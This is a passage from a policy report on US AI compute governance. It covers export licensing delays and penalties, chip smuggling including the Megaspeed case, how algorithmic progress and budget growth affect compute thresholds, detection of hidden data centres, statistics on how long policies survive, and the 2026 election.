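| Civil and criminal penalties | $16 million (2024) | $324 million (2025) |
| Indictments | 112 (2024) | 162 (2025) |

BIS describes its 62-day average as about the same as the 60 days in 2024. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China industry survey* (2026) compares it with the 38 days in 2023 and calls the system stagnant. Both comparisons are accurate, so most of the slowdown came before President Trump returned to office.

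However, the average leaves out pending applications. Some companies in the council's survey had applications pending for one to two years, although 56% said comparable licences used to take one to three months. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* also found much longer waits than the official average, but warns that its sample leans towards certain semiconductor exports. Chipmakers and their suppliers reported an average of 76 days for the first half of 2025, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. These figures come from companies that want faster licences, and those with the worst delays were probably the keenest to answer.

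Miller & Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update* attributes the slowdown partly to staff turnover and a long government shutdown. An exporter that gets no answer can't ship, so delay makes a rule stricter than its text. It also gives exporters a good argument against the rule. Only 30% of companies in the council's survey thought BIS largely or moderately kept to its own procedures and timelines, compared with 47% for other export control agencies.

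BIS can change how strict a list is by changing how it decides licence applications. By its own count, it granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List under President Biden, mostly for Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. In the last nine months of 2025 it granted 16, compared with about 390 at Biden's average rate. The bureau chose a flattering comparison, since by May 2026 it had also approved nearly 880,000 AI chips for Chinese buyers. But listed companies faced the same licence requirement under both presidents and got very different results.

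### Penalties and the violations nobody detects

Penalties rose twentyfold between 2024 and 2025, but most of the money comes from two cases, neither of which was about smuggled AI chips. Cadence, which makes chip design software, paid $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties for 2025. Applied Materials, which makes chip factory equipment, accounted for $252 million of the just over $258 million in civil penalties that BIS imposed in the first six and a half months of fiscal 2026.

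Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress in April 2026 that new agents would bring in fines worth three to ten times their cost. That may be true on average, but 290 more agents won't necessarily find more companies as rich as Applied Materials. An agency that had to justify its budget this way would also have a reason to pursue large American firms rather than small foreign smugglers, who usually can't pay. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) adds that government training and outreach for exporters slowed as penalties rose.

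The number of enforcement cases is a poor guide to the number of violations. Suppose smugglers commit 100 violations in a year and officials detect 10% of them, which makes 10 cases. The next year smugglers commit 50 violations and officials detect 40%, which makes 20 cases. Cases have doubled even though smuggling has halved. But cases would also have doubled if officials had still detected 10% and smugglers had committed 200 violations. An observer would need an independent estimate of smuggling to know which had happened.

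In 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published the best-known estimate of AI chip smuggling into China. It put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because the researchers had to rely on press reports and other scattered public evidence. Smuggling would be a minor problem at the low end of that range and a major source of China's computing power at the high end.

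Later prosecutions make the lowest figures look less likely to hold for the period since. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to export $2.5 billion of servers, made by the American company Super Micro, to China through Southeast Asia. At an assumed price of $40,000 for each chip and its share of a server, that would be about 62,500 chips, nearly half the think tank's median for a full year. The charges are unproven, and the servers may not all have reached China. Fortune (2026) reported in May that illegal shipments to China had continued despite nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures in semiconductor cases over 12 months.

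Licensing policy can still matter more than smuggling. The AI chips that BIS approved for Chinese buyers by May 2026 came to about six times the median smuggling estimate. If companies delivered them all, even perfect customs enforcement would not keep comparable chips out of China.

Violations can also take years to surface. In February 2026, a BIS official asked Congress to extend the time limit for bringing export cases from five years to ten. A rise in cases this year may therefore reflect smuggling under an earlier policy, and violations of today's rules may not appear in the figures until after the next presidential election.

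### Megaspeed: the same powers, seventeen months apart

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, spent about $2 billion on Nvidia processors, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. The newspaper reported allegations that Megaspeed let Chinese companies use the chips or sent them on to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

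The Commerce and Justice departments published a timeline in November 2026, which The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) sets out:

1. In 2024 Commerce noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation.
2. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
3. In June 2025 BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list the same month.
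4. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments announced no charges.

The handover to Justice is the most disputed step. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents had spent months on the case when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case moved to Justice in late 2025. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure. The known dates fit two explanations. The transfer could mean that the case was becoming more serious, since only Justice can bring criminal charges, or it could have given Commerce an excuse to stop acting on its own.

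Commerce could have added Megaspeed to the Entity List without a conviction. Officials may sensibly delay a listing to avoid warning a suspect, but that reason was weak once agents had interviewed the chief executive. Nvidia's own ban made a listing less urgent, although it didn't bind other sellers and Nvidia could have lifted it without telling anyone.

The New York Times published the spying allegations against a former Megaspeed executive at the end of October 2026. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, wrote to Lutnick on 15 November that his department had delayed restrictions despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Republicans also criticized the department. According to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce "had the pen", and Senator Pete Ricketts proposed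 a bill to force a decision within 30 days. House Democrats opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family had influenced his decisions.

The two departments answered that the investigation showed "the excellent work" of Commerce under Lutnick, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. They added that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six other semiconductor smuggling investigations. This was a fair defence of their general record, but it didn't explain why Megaspeed was still not on the list.

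On 23 November, 25 days after the newspaper story and about seventeen months after the inspection, Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia. *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, by Eastland and Diaz, quotes BIS's reason: a "significant risk" that the companies would divert chips to unauthorised users. Unless investigators had learned something important since June 2025, they could probably have reached that conclusion much earlier. Commerce had the same legal power throughout, so public pressure is the most likely reason it finally acted.

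The delay may also reflect a general freeze on new listings rather than special treatment for an Nvidia customer. According to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), Commerce had added no organisations to the list since October 2025. Reuters had reported in June that the government was holding off on listing the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT. A general freeze of thirteen months looks more like an effort to protect relations with Beijing. If so, enforcement was part of the bargaining even when the published rules stayed the same.

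Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that Commerce left out of Megaspeed's listing a note that extends some listings to foreign-made goods containing or using American technology. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argued that Megaspeed could therefore still obtain Nvidia chips, because most of them are made in Taiwan. BIS replied that its general chip rules already cover advanced AI chips wherever they are made. BIS seems right about the most advanced chips, and the listing adds a presumption that license applications will be denied, but McGuire's objection is stronger for less advanced chips.

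HK01's *美商務部聯手司法部查Megaspeed 澄清調查遭拖延傳聞* reports that Singapore police, in a parallel investigation, did not find enough evidence that the former chief executive had made false statements when buying servers. They warned her for giving false information about her role in the company, and were still investigating Megaspeed and six people. If two governments can't determine in two years what happened to $2 billion of equipment, they probably miss many smaller cases.

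### How better algorithms shrink a limit

Peter Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a capability takes C₀ operations today and efficiency improves g times a year, then after t years it takes:

C(t) = C₀ ÷ gᵗ

For a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today, the two ends of the range give very different results.

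| Years from now | Efficiency improves 3 times a year | Efficiency improves 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²² |

The American state laws, which set a threshold of 10²⁶, would stop covering new models with this capability almost immediately. The European threshold of 10²⁵ would cover them for just over two years at the slower rate and less than seven months at the faster one.

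The November 2026 export rule's limit on rented computing is equivalent to 757 H100s. Running at 40% of their peak speed, these chips would take more than ten years to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. After two years of progress, they could train an equally capable model in about 14 months at the slower rate of progress, or about 26 hours at the faster rate.

The range is so wide partly because researchers measure different things. Some look only at the first, most expensive stage of training. Others compare how much compute later developers needed to match an earlier model, so their estimates also include the benefits of better data and of learning from the earlier model's answers. The faster rates are therefore more relevant to a government that wants to stop others from copying a capability than to one that wants to delay its first appearance.

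A compute limit might also slow the algorithmic progress that weakens it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need compute to develop and test better algorithms, and that some methods require them to train large models. This effect is strongest if the limit applies everywhere. American export controls, for example, leave American laboratories free to experiment, and developers in China can use any method those laboratories publish.

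### How growing budgets widen it

A fixed threshold also catches more developers as they spend more on training. A company whose largest training run takes 10²⁵ operations will pass 10²⁶ in about 20 months if its compute keeps doubling every six months. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) found around 20 models above the European threshold at the end of 2024, up from the three or four that Heim and colleagues had counted early that year.

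The next table uses invented numbers to show how this creates opponents. It groups 32 developers by the size of their largest training run, in bands that each span a factor of four. Every developer quadruples its compute each year and so moves up one band.

| Largest run today | Developers | Year they pass 10²⁶ | Total covered by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁶ | 1 | already covered | 1 |
| 2.5 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | 3 | 1 | 4 |
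| 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| 1.6 × 10²⁴ to 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 20 | 3 | 32 |

The first company covered is probably rich and may already do what the law requires. By the third year, most of the companies covered are smaller and can argue, often truthfully, that lawmakers never meant to cover them. Mid-sized American banks made this argument against the $50 billion threshold and won. Large groups are harder to organise, as Olson argued, but legislators may sympathise more with small firms in many districts than with one very large company.

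Rising efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold over time, while growing budgets are a reason to raise it. To keep covering the capability that took 10²⁶ operations at the start, even at the slower rate of progress, a government would have to lower the threshold to 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years. To keep covering only the original developer, it would have to raise the threshold to 1.6 × 10²⁷, which is 144 times the lower figure. One threshold can't achieve both aims, so officials have to decide whether they are regulating a level of danger or a group of leading companies. Developers will usually favour the second aim, because the restriction then stops applying to them as the frontier advances.

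### Hooker's criticism and the replies

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, made the best-known case against fixed thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold is likely to miss dangerous models and catch harmless ones. In a passage quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos, she objected that many large improvements are "completely ignored by compute thresholds" because they add nothing to the measured training compute. She preferred thresholds that change with the technology, used alongside other measures of risk.

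Pistillo and Villalobos reply that regulators can fix how compute is counted. They would include fine-tuning, or further training for particular uses, once it exceeds 15% of the original compute. They would also allow for a compute saving of up to tenfold when a developer builds on an existing model. A model that took 5 × 10²⁴ operations on top of an earlier model would count as up to 5 × 10²⁵, well above the European threshold.

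Inference, the computing a finished model does when it answers, is harder to include. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more of it than usual can make up for about 100 times less training. But when training ends, neither the developer nor the regulator knows how much inference customers will pay for. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), none of the existing training thresholds imposed duties on inference. The November 2026 export rule partly covers inference, because it limits the chips a customer can rent, whatever they are used for.

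*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defends thresholds on more practical grounds. Lawmakers in almost every field use them to narrow their focus, as when federal labour law exempts some businesses with less than $500,000 in annual sales. They often can't measure what they ideally would, so they use something they can count instead. On this view, officials use a compute threshold only to choose which developers to examine more closely, and judge the danger afterwards.

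That answers Hooker's complaint about harmless models, since a developer caught by mistake loses little if the closer look is quick. It doesn't help with dangerous models below the threshold, which never get a closer look. The European Commission can deal with some of these by designating a smaller model or changing the threshold. But Ansari notes that the AI Act has no automatic formula for updating the threshold, so each change gives companies another chance to lobby.

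*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests, rather than by a compute figure. This definition stays current as algorithms improve and budgets grow. But it would stop covering a model once competitors had moved more than a year ahead, even if the model was just as dangerous as before. Officials also can't test a model before it exists, so the definition would not help them decide who may start a large training run. Compute is still the most practical measure for that decision, provided somebody has the power to change the threshold and does so.

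### When a data centre becomes too small to find

If the compute needed for dangerous training keeps falling, governments will have to monitor smaller and smaller data centres. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask how small data centres can get before this monitoring stops working. They divide enforcement of an international agreement into three tasks: keeping known data centres within the rules, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden chips that already exist. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because inspectors can only monitor data centres they know about.

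They put the breakdown point at roughly 10,000 H100s or the equivalent, and reach it as follows:

1. A data centre of that size draws about 10 megawatts and has to get rid of the same amount of heat.
2. At that scale operators usually install large water-cooled equipment, which looks odd on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of smaller American commercial buildings have a cooling tower.
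3. In the open research they rely on, a classifier that looked for data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it.
4. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. At 100, the whole installation fits in a 12-metre container.

Electricity records become less useful in a similar way. The paper cites estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could plausibly visit the first group but would struggle with the second.

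Ownership records don't account for every chip. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000 chips, though the untraced chips aren't necessarily smuggled or hidden.

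The figure of 10,000 assumes that nobody is trying to hide. If somebody is, the paper can't rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. It also assumes that the agreement's other two tasks succeed, and it leaves out consumer chips, legal and diplomatic obstacles, and what governments would do after finding a violation. The paper could also be too pessimistic about detection, since four missed sites are a tiny sample and intelligence agencies can probably find smaller facilities than public researchers can.

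How soon the breakdown point matters depends on the efficiency estimates. Suppose a government wants to prevent secret training runs of up to 100 days. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H100s can perform about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations in that time. The table shows how long it would take until that much compute is enough to produce a dangerous capability, but nobody knows which row is right.

| Operations the capability takes today | Wait if efficiency improves 3 times a year | Wait if it improves 60 times a year |
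|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 1 year | 3 months |
| 10²⁷ | 3 years | 10 months |
| 10²⁸ | 5 years | 17 months |

Better chips would shorten these waits. Satellites detect a site's cooling, so the limit is in practice closer to a 10-megawatt power cap than to a cap on the number of H100s, and each new generation of chips does more computation with the same electricity.

The breakdown point is more serious for an arms-control agreement than for most conditions on developers. A company that sells an AI model to the public can't easily hide that it trained one, and its staff, investors and cloud providers all know something about how it did so. But the American limit on rented computing is a thirteenth of the size that Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find, and a customer may use its 757 chips inside a much larger, legal data centre. Officials can't see a breach of that limit from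 outside the building, so they must rely on the operator's customer records.

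## Statistics on how long policies survive, and surveys of public support

Nobody has calculated how long AI rules usually last, because there are too few of them and the oldest are only about four years old. Political scientists and economists have calculated this for federal agencies, executive orders, statutes and referendum measures. Many of these lasted for decades, but the researchers mostly measured whether a policy still existed, not how strictly officials enforced it.

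### The hazard rate

The hazard rate is the chance that a policy ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. Suppose a country adopts 200 rules on the same day.

| Year | Rules at the start | Rules that end | Hazard rate | Share of the 200 still in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 20 | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 180 | 36 | 20% | 72% |
| 3 | 144 | 18 | 12.5% | 63% |

Fewer rules end in year 3 than in year 1, but the hazard rate is higher because fewer rules are left. The share still in force after year 3 is the product of the yearly chances of survival, 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.875 = 0.63. A jump in the hazard rate like the one in year 2 might follow a change of government.

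Many policies are still in force when a study ends, so researchers don't know how long they will last. Leaving them out would make policies look shorter-lived than they are. Researchers using survival analysis include these policies but count only the years observed. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, would so far count as a policy that has lasted nearly a year and has not ended.

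### Agencies and programmes

The political scientist Herbert Kaufman helped create the belief that government agencies almost never end. Only 27 of the 421 agencies he studied had ended, but his sample left out every agency that began after 1923 and ended before 1973. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) avoided this problem by listing the federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, except advisory bodies and a few other types. Of these 426 agencies, 251 had ended by the close of 1997. Lewis gives the share as 62%, but 251 ÷ 426 is 59%, which is also the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

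His data cover 6,550 years of agency life, so on average about 3.8% of agencies ended each year. If that rate were constant, half of new agencies would be gone within 18 years.

An agency can end while its work continues. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, for example, it gave the remaining duties to a new Surface Transportation Board. Lewis counts an agency as ended if its name, location and functions all changed, even if its staff kept some of their old work. A new name alone doesn't count, so the renaming of the AI Safety Institute as CAISI in 2025 would not have registered as an ending, although the administration meant it to signal a change of purpose.

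To find out which agencies were most at risk, Lewis used a Cox model, a standard method in survival analysis:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

h₀(t) is the baseline hazard rate at age t. Each x records a fact about the agency or that year's politics, usually as 1 if it is true and 0 if not, and each b measures how much that fact raises or lowers the hazard rate. For agencies that Congress created by statute, b is −0.73. Since e^−0.73 is 0.48, their hazard rate was about half that of agencies that the executive branch created by itself. The rate was about 67% higher when the president was from a different party than the president who was in office when the agency was created.

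The next table uses these two estimates to show an agency's chance of lasting ten years if the president is friendly, or unfriendly, throughout. It assumes an invented baseline hazard rate of 5% a year for an agency created by the executive when a friendly president is in office.

| Who created the agency | Friendly president | Unfriendly president |
|---|---|---|
| The executive branch | 60% | 42% |
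| Congress, by statute | 78% | 66% |

On these estimates, a statutory agency under an unfriendly president is slightly safer than an executive one under a friendly president, because 0.48 × 1.67 is about 0.80. But the estimates are only correlations. Congress may pass statutes mainly for agencies that already have broad support and might have lasted without one.

Agencies created when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress were in most danger when the other party later controlled both. They were then about 20% less likely to survive ten years. The hazard rate was about two and a half times as high in wartime, when presidents reorganise the government. It was also about 8% higher for each extra percentage point of unemployment, though that estimate is less certain.

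Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell found a similar pattern in *After Enactment* (2010), which followed federal domestic programmes that began between 1971 and 2003. A programme's survival depended strongly on how far the party make-up of Congress had moved since its creation. This is also a correlation, and a shift in Congress usually comes with other changes, such as a recession or a new public mood.

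Carpenter and Lewis (2004) argue in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that a government agency isn't necessarily safe once it has survived its first few years. In their model, politicians end an agency only after they have learned how well it performs, so the hazard rate, or the risk of termination at a given age, doesn't simply fall as the agency gets older. A new AI regulator could have a quiet first year because politicians haven't judged it yet.

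### Executive orders

Presidents have revoked only about a quarter of all executive orders. This overstates how durable orders are, since many survive because they no longer do anything. In 1986 President Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once that had remained legally in force for years after they stopped having any effect. His officials called them "obsolete or inactive".

*To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower 2017) explains how long an executive order lasts partly by features fixed when the president signs it and partly by later political changes. Its survival analysis covers 1937 to 2013. Reagan's mass revocation accounts for about 23% of all revocations in the data, and the main estimates are weaker without it. The results are also correlational, because presidents don't choose at random which policies to make by executive order.

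New presidents used to revoke few of their predecessors' executive orders. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's in 2009, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's in 2017. Each predecessor had signed more than 270 orders, and the highest share revoked was about 7%. But on his first day back in office in 2025, Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including the order on AI, in a single document. Rates based on data up to 2013 therefore probably understate the risk to an order today.

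*Persistent Unilateral Action* uses a formal model to show how an executive order might last even though a later president is free to revoke it. If the order strengthens a weak interest group, that group can soften opposition to the policy, which may make it harder for a later president to reverse. Biden's short-lived order on AI had little chance to do this. An order that funded a network of testing laboratories might have a better chance.

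### Laws that survive but change

Congress amends its laws tens of thousands of times in each two-year term, so counting only repeals would miss most changes. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied how long significant laws remain unchanged. They found that laws were less stable if the coalition behind them was politically diverse, for instance because different parties held the presidency and Congress, or because the House and Senate disagreed.

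This complicates the usual advice to seek support from both parties. A bill that Democrats in Congress and President Trump agree on in 2027 would come from a divided government, so Maltzman and Shipan's findings suggest that a later Congress would amend it sooner. However, such a bill may be the only kind that can pass before 2029. Their measure also counts amendments that strengthen a law the same as those that weaken it, and for a compute threshold, frequent amendment could even be a good sign.

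Divided government may also protect existing laws. Lewis found that agencies were terminated at about twice the rate when one party held both the presidency and Congress. A new AI regulator might therefore be fairly safe until January 2029 and more at risk after that. BIS rules lack this protection because the president's officials can change them without Congress.

### Close votes and the effect of passing a policy

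Studies of how long policies survive can't easily show whether passing a policy made a lasting difference. A popular policy may last because it is popular, and if it had failed the first time, its supporters might soon have passed it anyway.

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff avoided much of this problem by studying close votes, in research described in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023). He traced more than 800 state policies that American voters had narrowly passed or rejected since 1900. A measure that gets 50.4% of the vote isn't much more popular than one that gets 49.6%, and the difference may come down to the weather on polling day. If the first is law decades later and the second is not, passage itself is the likely cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Of the studies discussed so far, only this one has a strong claim to show cause and effect.

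His method works roughly like this:

1. Find the referendums whose result was within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing.
2. Record whether each policy, or a version of it, was in force in each later year.
3. Estimate the difference between policies just above the threshold and policies just below it.

After 100 years, just under 80% of the policies that had barely passed were in force. Just under 40% of those that had barely failed were also in force, because voters or legislators had adopted them later. Passing a measure therefore made it about 40 percentage points more likely to be law a century later. This effect is large, but only about half of what one would infer from the 80% survival rate alone.

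By contrast, only about 2% of Lewis's agencies would remain after a century at a constant hazard rate of 3.8% a year. The difference is partly because a policy can outlast the agency that carries it out. Freitas-Groff found a similar pattern in smaller samples of congressional legislation and foreign referendums, so the result isn't limited to American states.

He thinks policies last mainly because people stop paying attention to them. Referendums take place when interest is unusually high, and afterwards voters and politicians move on. He found no evidence that people change their minds in response to a policy, or that policies generate support for themselves. This conflicts with the theory of policy feedback, although its best-known cases, such as public pensions, may be exceptions among hundreds of more ordinary measures.

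Policies were less durable if they had received a lot of news coverage before the campaign or directly affected many people. A policy's importance or expense made no clear difference. Freitas-Groff also found that when a bill failed in Congress, a weaker version often passed later. Policies that are easy to bargain over, such as tax rates, depended less on the result of one vote.

Losing campaigns often try again. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) uses the same kind of comparison for local votes on preserving land. Towns that narrowly rejected a measure went on to hold, on average, about 0.5 more referendums than towns that narrowly passed one. This supports Freitas-Groff's finding that a narrow defeat often only delays a policy.

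### What the rates imply for AI rules

| How the government makes the AI rule | Closest evidence | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Thrower on revocations, 1937–2013 | Most orders survive on paper, but a hostile successor can end one in a day |
| Agency rule | None of these studies measures agency rules directly | Probably easier to weaken than a statute, since officials can amend it themselves |
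| Statute | Maltzman and Shipan on amendments, Freitas-Groff on close votes | Likely to stay in force, but with changed terms |

The lack of evidence on agency rules is the most serious gap, because BIS has made nearly all the American rules on compute. Freitas-Groff guesses that regulations behave broadly like referendum measures but are more likely to be weakened. That fits BIS's licence requirement, which has survived since 2022 although officials have repeatedly changed its terms.

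The record of federal AI rules is too short to estimate their hazard rate precisely. The chip licence requirement, Biden's order and the AI Diffusion Rule had been legally in force for a combined total of about 7.2 years by December 2026, and two of the three had ended. That gives a crude hazard rate of about 28% a year, more than seven times the rate for Lewis's agencies. But with only two endings, the data are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to nearly 100%. Including the state laws would lower the estimate, because none of them has ended.

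AI rules may also differ from most of the policies in these studies. A limit on training compute goes out of date much faster than a land preservation measure. AI also attracts far more attention than an ordinary state referendum, and Freitas-Groff's evidence suggests that greater attention makes a rule less likely to last. A threshold is also easy to bargain over, because it can be raised or lowered without anyone having to defend repeal. An AI statute will therefore most likely follow the pattern of the 1997 law on computer exports, which stayed in force while presidents raised its threshold.

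### The 2026 election

In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress and gained six governorships, for a total of 30, after a campaign in which AI was unusually prominent. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56% of voters in an exit poll called them a "crucial or major factor". Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres.

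The exit poll figure is weak evidence of support for conditions on developers. It combines AI with data centres, so a voter angry about electricity bills would give the same answer as one who feared a dangerous model. It also combines "crucial" with "major", and doesn't show whether voters wanted stricter or looser rules. Lau and colleagues write that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy, which reasonably describes how politicians will read the result.

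The Democrats' victory has other possible explanations. The president's party has lost House seats in nearly every midterm election since the 1930s, so the Democrats would probably have gained seats in 2026 even if AI had not come up in the campaign.

The ballot measures are better evidence that people want restrictions, because voters were choosing a policy and not only expressing a concern. But a measure that keeps a data centre out of one county doesn't require any developer to test a model, and the company may build in the next county instead. Freitas-Groff's findings suggest that most of these measures will last, though this is less certain because they attracted so much attention.

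Congress could also ease much of the anger about data centres without regulating developers. On 9 November the Senate voted 73–25 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would direct federal energy regulators to protect other customers from the costs of data centres. A House bill would make data centres pay the full cost of the energy and infrastructure they need. If bills like these lowered household electricity costs, many of the 56% might lose interest, leaving the campaign for safety conditions with fewer allies.

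Some of the winners did connect the two issues. According to Crowell & Moring, William Lawrence, a Michigan Democrat, built his House campaign on opposition to local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development. Abdul El-Sayed, Michigan's new senator, proposed a ban on superintelligence and an independent safety agency. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House.

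### Money on both sides

The AI industry began organising more than a year before the election. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light regulation, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, including some from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. These early sums don't show what either side had spent by November.

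The early imbalance fits Olson's prediction that a few companies with a lot at stake will outspend a scattered public. But one of the largest developers paid for part of the opposing campaign, so the industry wasn't united. A large budget also did not keep AI off the agenda. It is harder to tell whether the spending changed individual races, because donors often back candidates who are already likely to win.

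Companies also lobby whoever holds office after the election. By the end of November Nvidia was looking for Democratic lobbyists, according to Lau and colleagues. The company will have people in Washington every week, even though voters may not think about chip licences again for two years.

### Whether public concern lasts

A single election can't show lasting support because it measures opinion once, while candidates and journalists are working hard to hold people's attention. Asking the same question repeatedly gives better evidence. Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

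| Year of Pew survey | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% |
| 2022 | 38% |
| 2023 | 52% |
| 2025 | 50% |

Concern rose sharply in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and was almost as high two years later, which suggests that worry about AI is more than a passing reaction to the news. But people can be concerned about AI for many reasons, including jobs, fraud and schoolwork, and few have an opinion on training thresholds. The series in the table also ends before the events of 2026, so it can't show whether the stronger feeling around the election will last.

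Support for restrictions may also depend on their downsides. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. This question is better than one that mentions no downside, but slower development is an abstract loss. People might answer differently if the downside were a higher bill for a service they use at work, or a Chinese lead in military technology. Researchers could test this better by randomly assigning people to read about different downsides and comparing their support for the same rule.

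Both surveys and survival studies indicate that a change of party doesn't automatically end a policy. Most agencies survive an unfriendly president, and concern about AI stayed high through the change of president in 2025. The evidence on the value of public attention is mixed. Campaigners need attention to pass a law, and they got more of it than ever before in the 2026 election. But in Freitas-Groff's data, policies lasted partly because people stopped thinking about them, and the most closely watched ones were less secure.

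Fading public attention would probably harm conditions on compute access more than it harmed the average referendum measure. A ban on a particular farming practice still works if voters forget it, but a compute condition needs enforcement funding every year and regular decisions about its threshold. Once the public stops watching, the regulated companies will have more influence over both the funding and the threshold.

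The people who won office in the election may sustain some of that attention. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, whose leaders include the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran. House members are up for election again in 2028, but El-Sayed's Senate term runs until early January 2033, a few weeks before the next presidential term ends.

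## Legal and technical designs meant to make conditions last

Officials can weaken a condition on compute access when few voters are paying attention. Several designs are meant to prevent this by changing who has to act and what happens if nobody does. They include clauses in bills and locks inside chips. Most have only been proposed, so the case for them rests mainly on reasoning and on comparisons with older regimes.

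### Three ways to change a threshold

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, has the strictest procedure for changing which models it covers. Developers would have to put any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train through Energy Department tests before release, or pay at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of the models covered, but under the official text from the U.S. Congress, the change could not take effect until "a joint resolution approving the rule is enacted into law". That requires approval by both houses and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto, so changing the definition would be about as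 hard as passing a new law.

This clause would stop an official from raising or lowering the threshold alone. Presidents raised the computer limit that way in the 1990s. If Congress did nothing, the fixed figure would miss more of the dangerous models and cover more companies each year. The bill was still in committee in March 2026, when Senator Marsha Blackburn became a cosponsor, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026).

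The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let an under secretary of commerce "increase" the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The official could raise the 10²⁶ figure, or the revenue and spending levels that determine which developers have the heaviest duties. At least every two years, the official would have to decide whether an increase was warranted and publish the reasons. A new threshold would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

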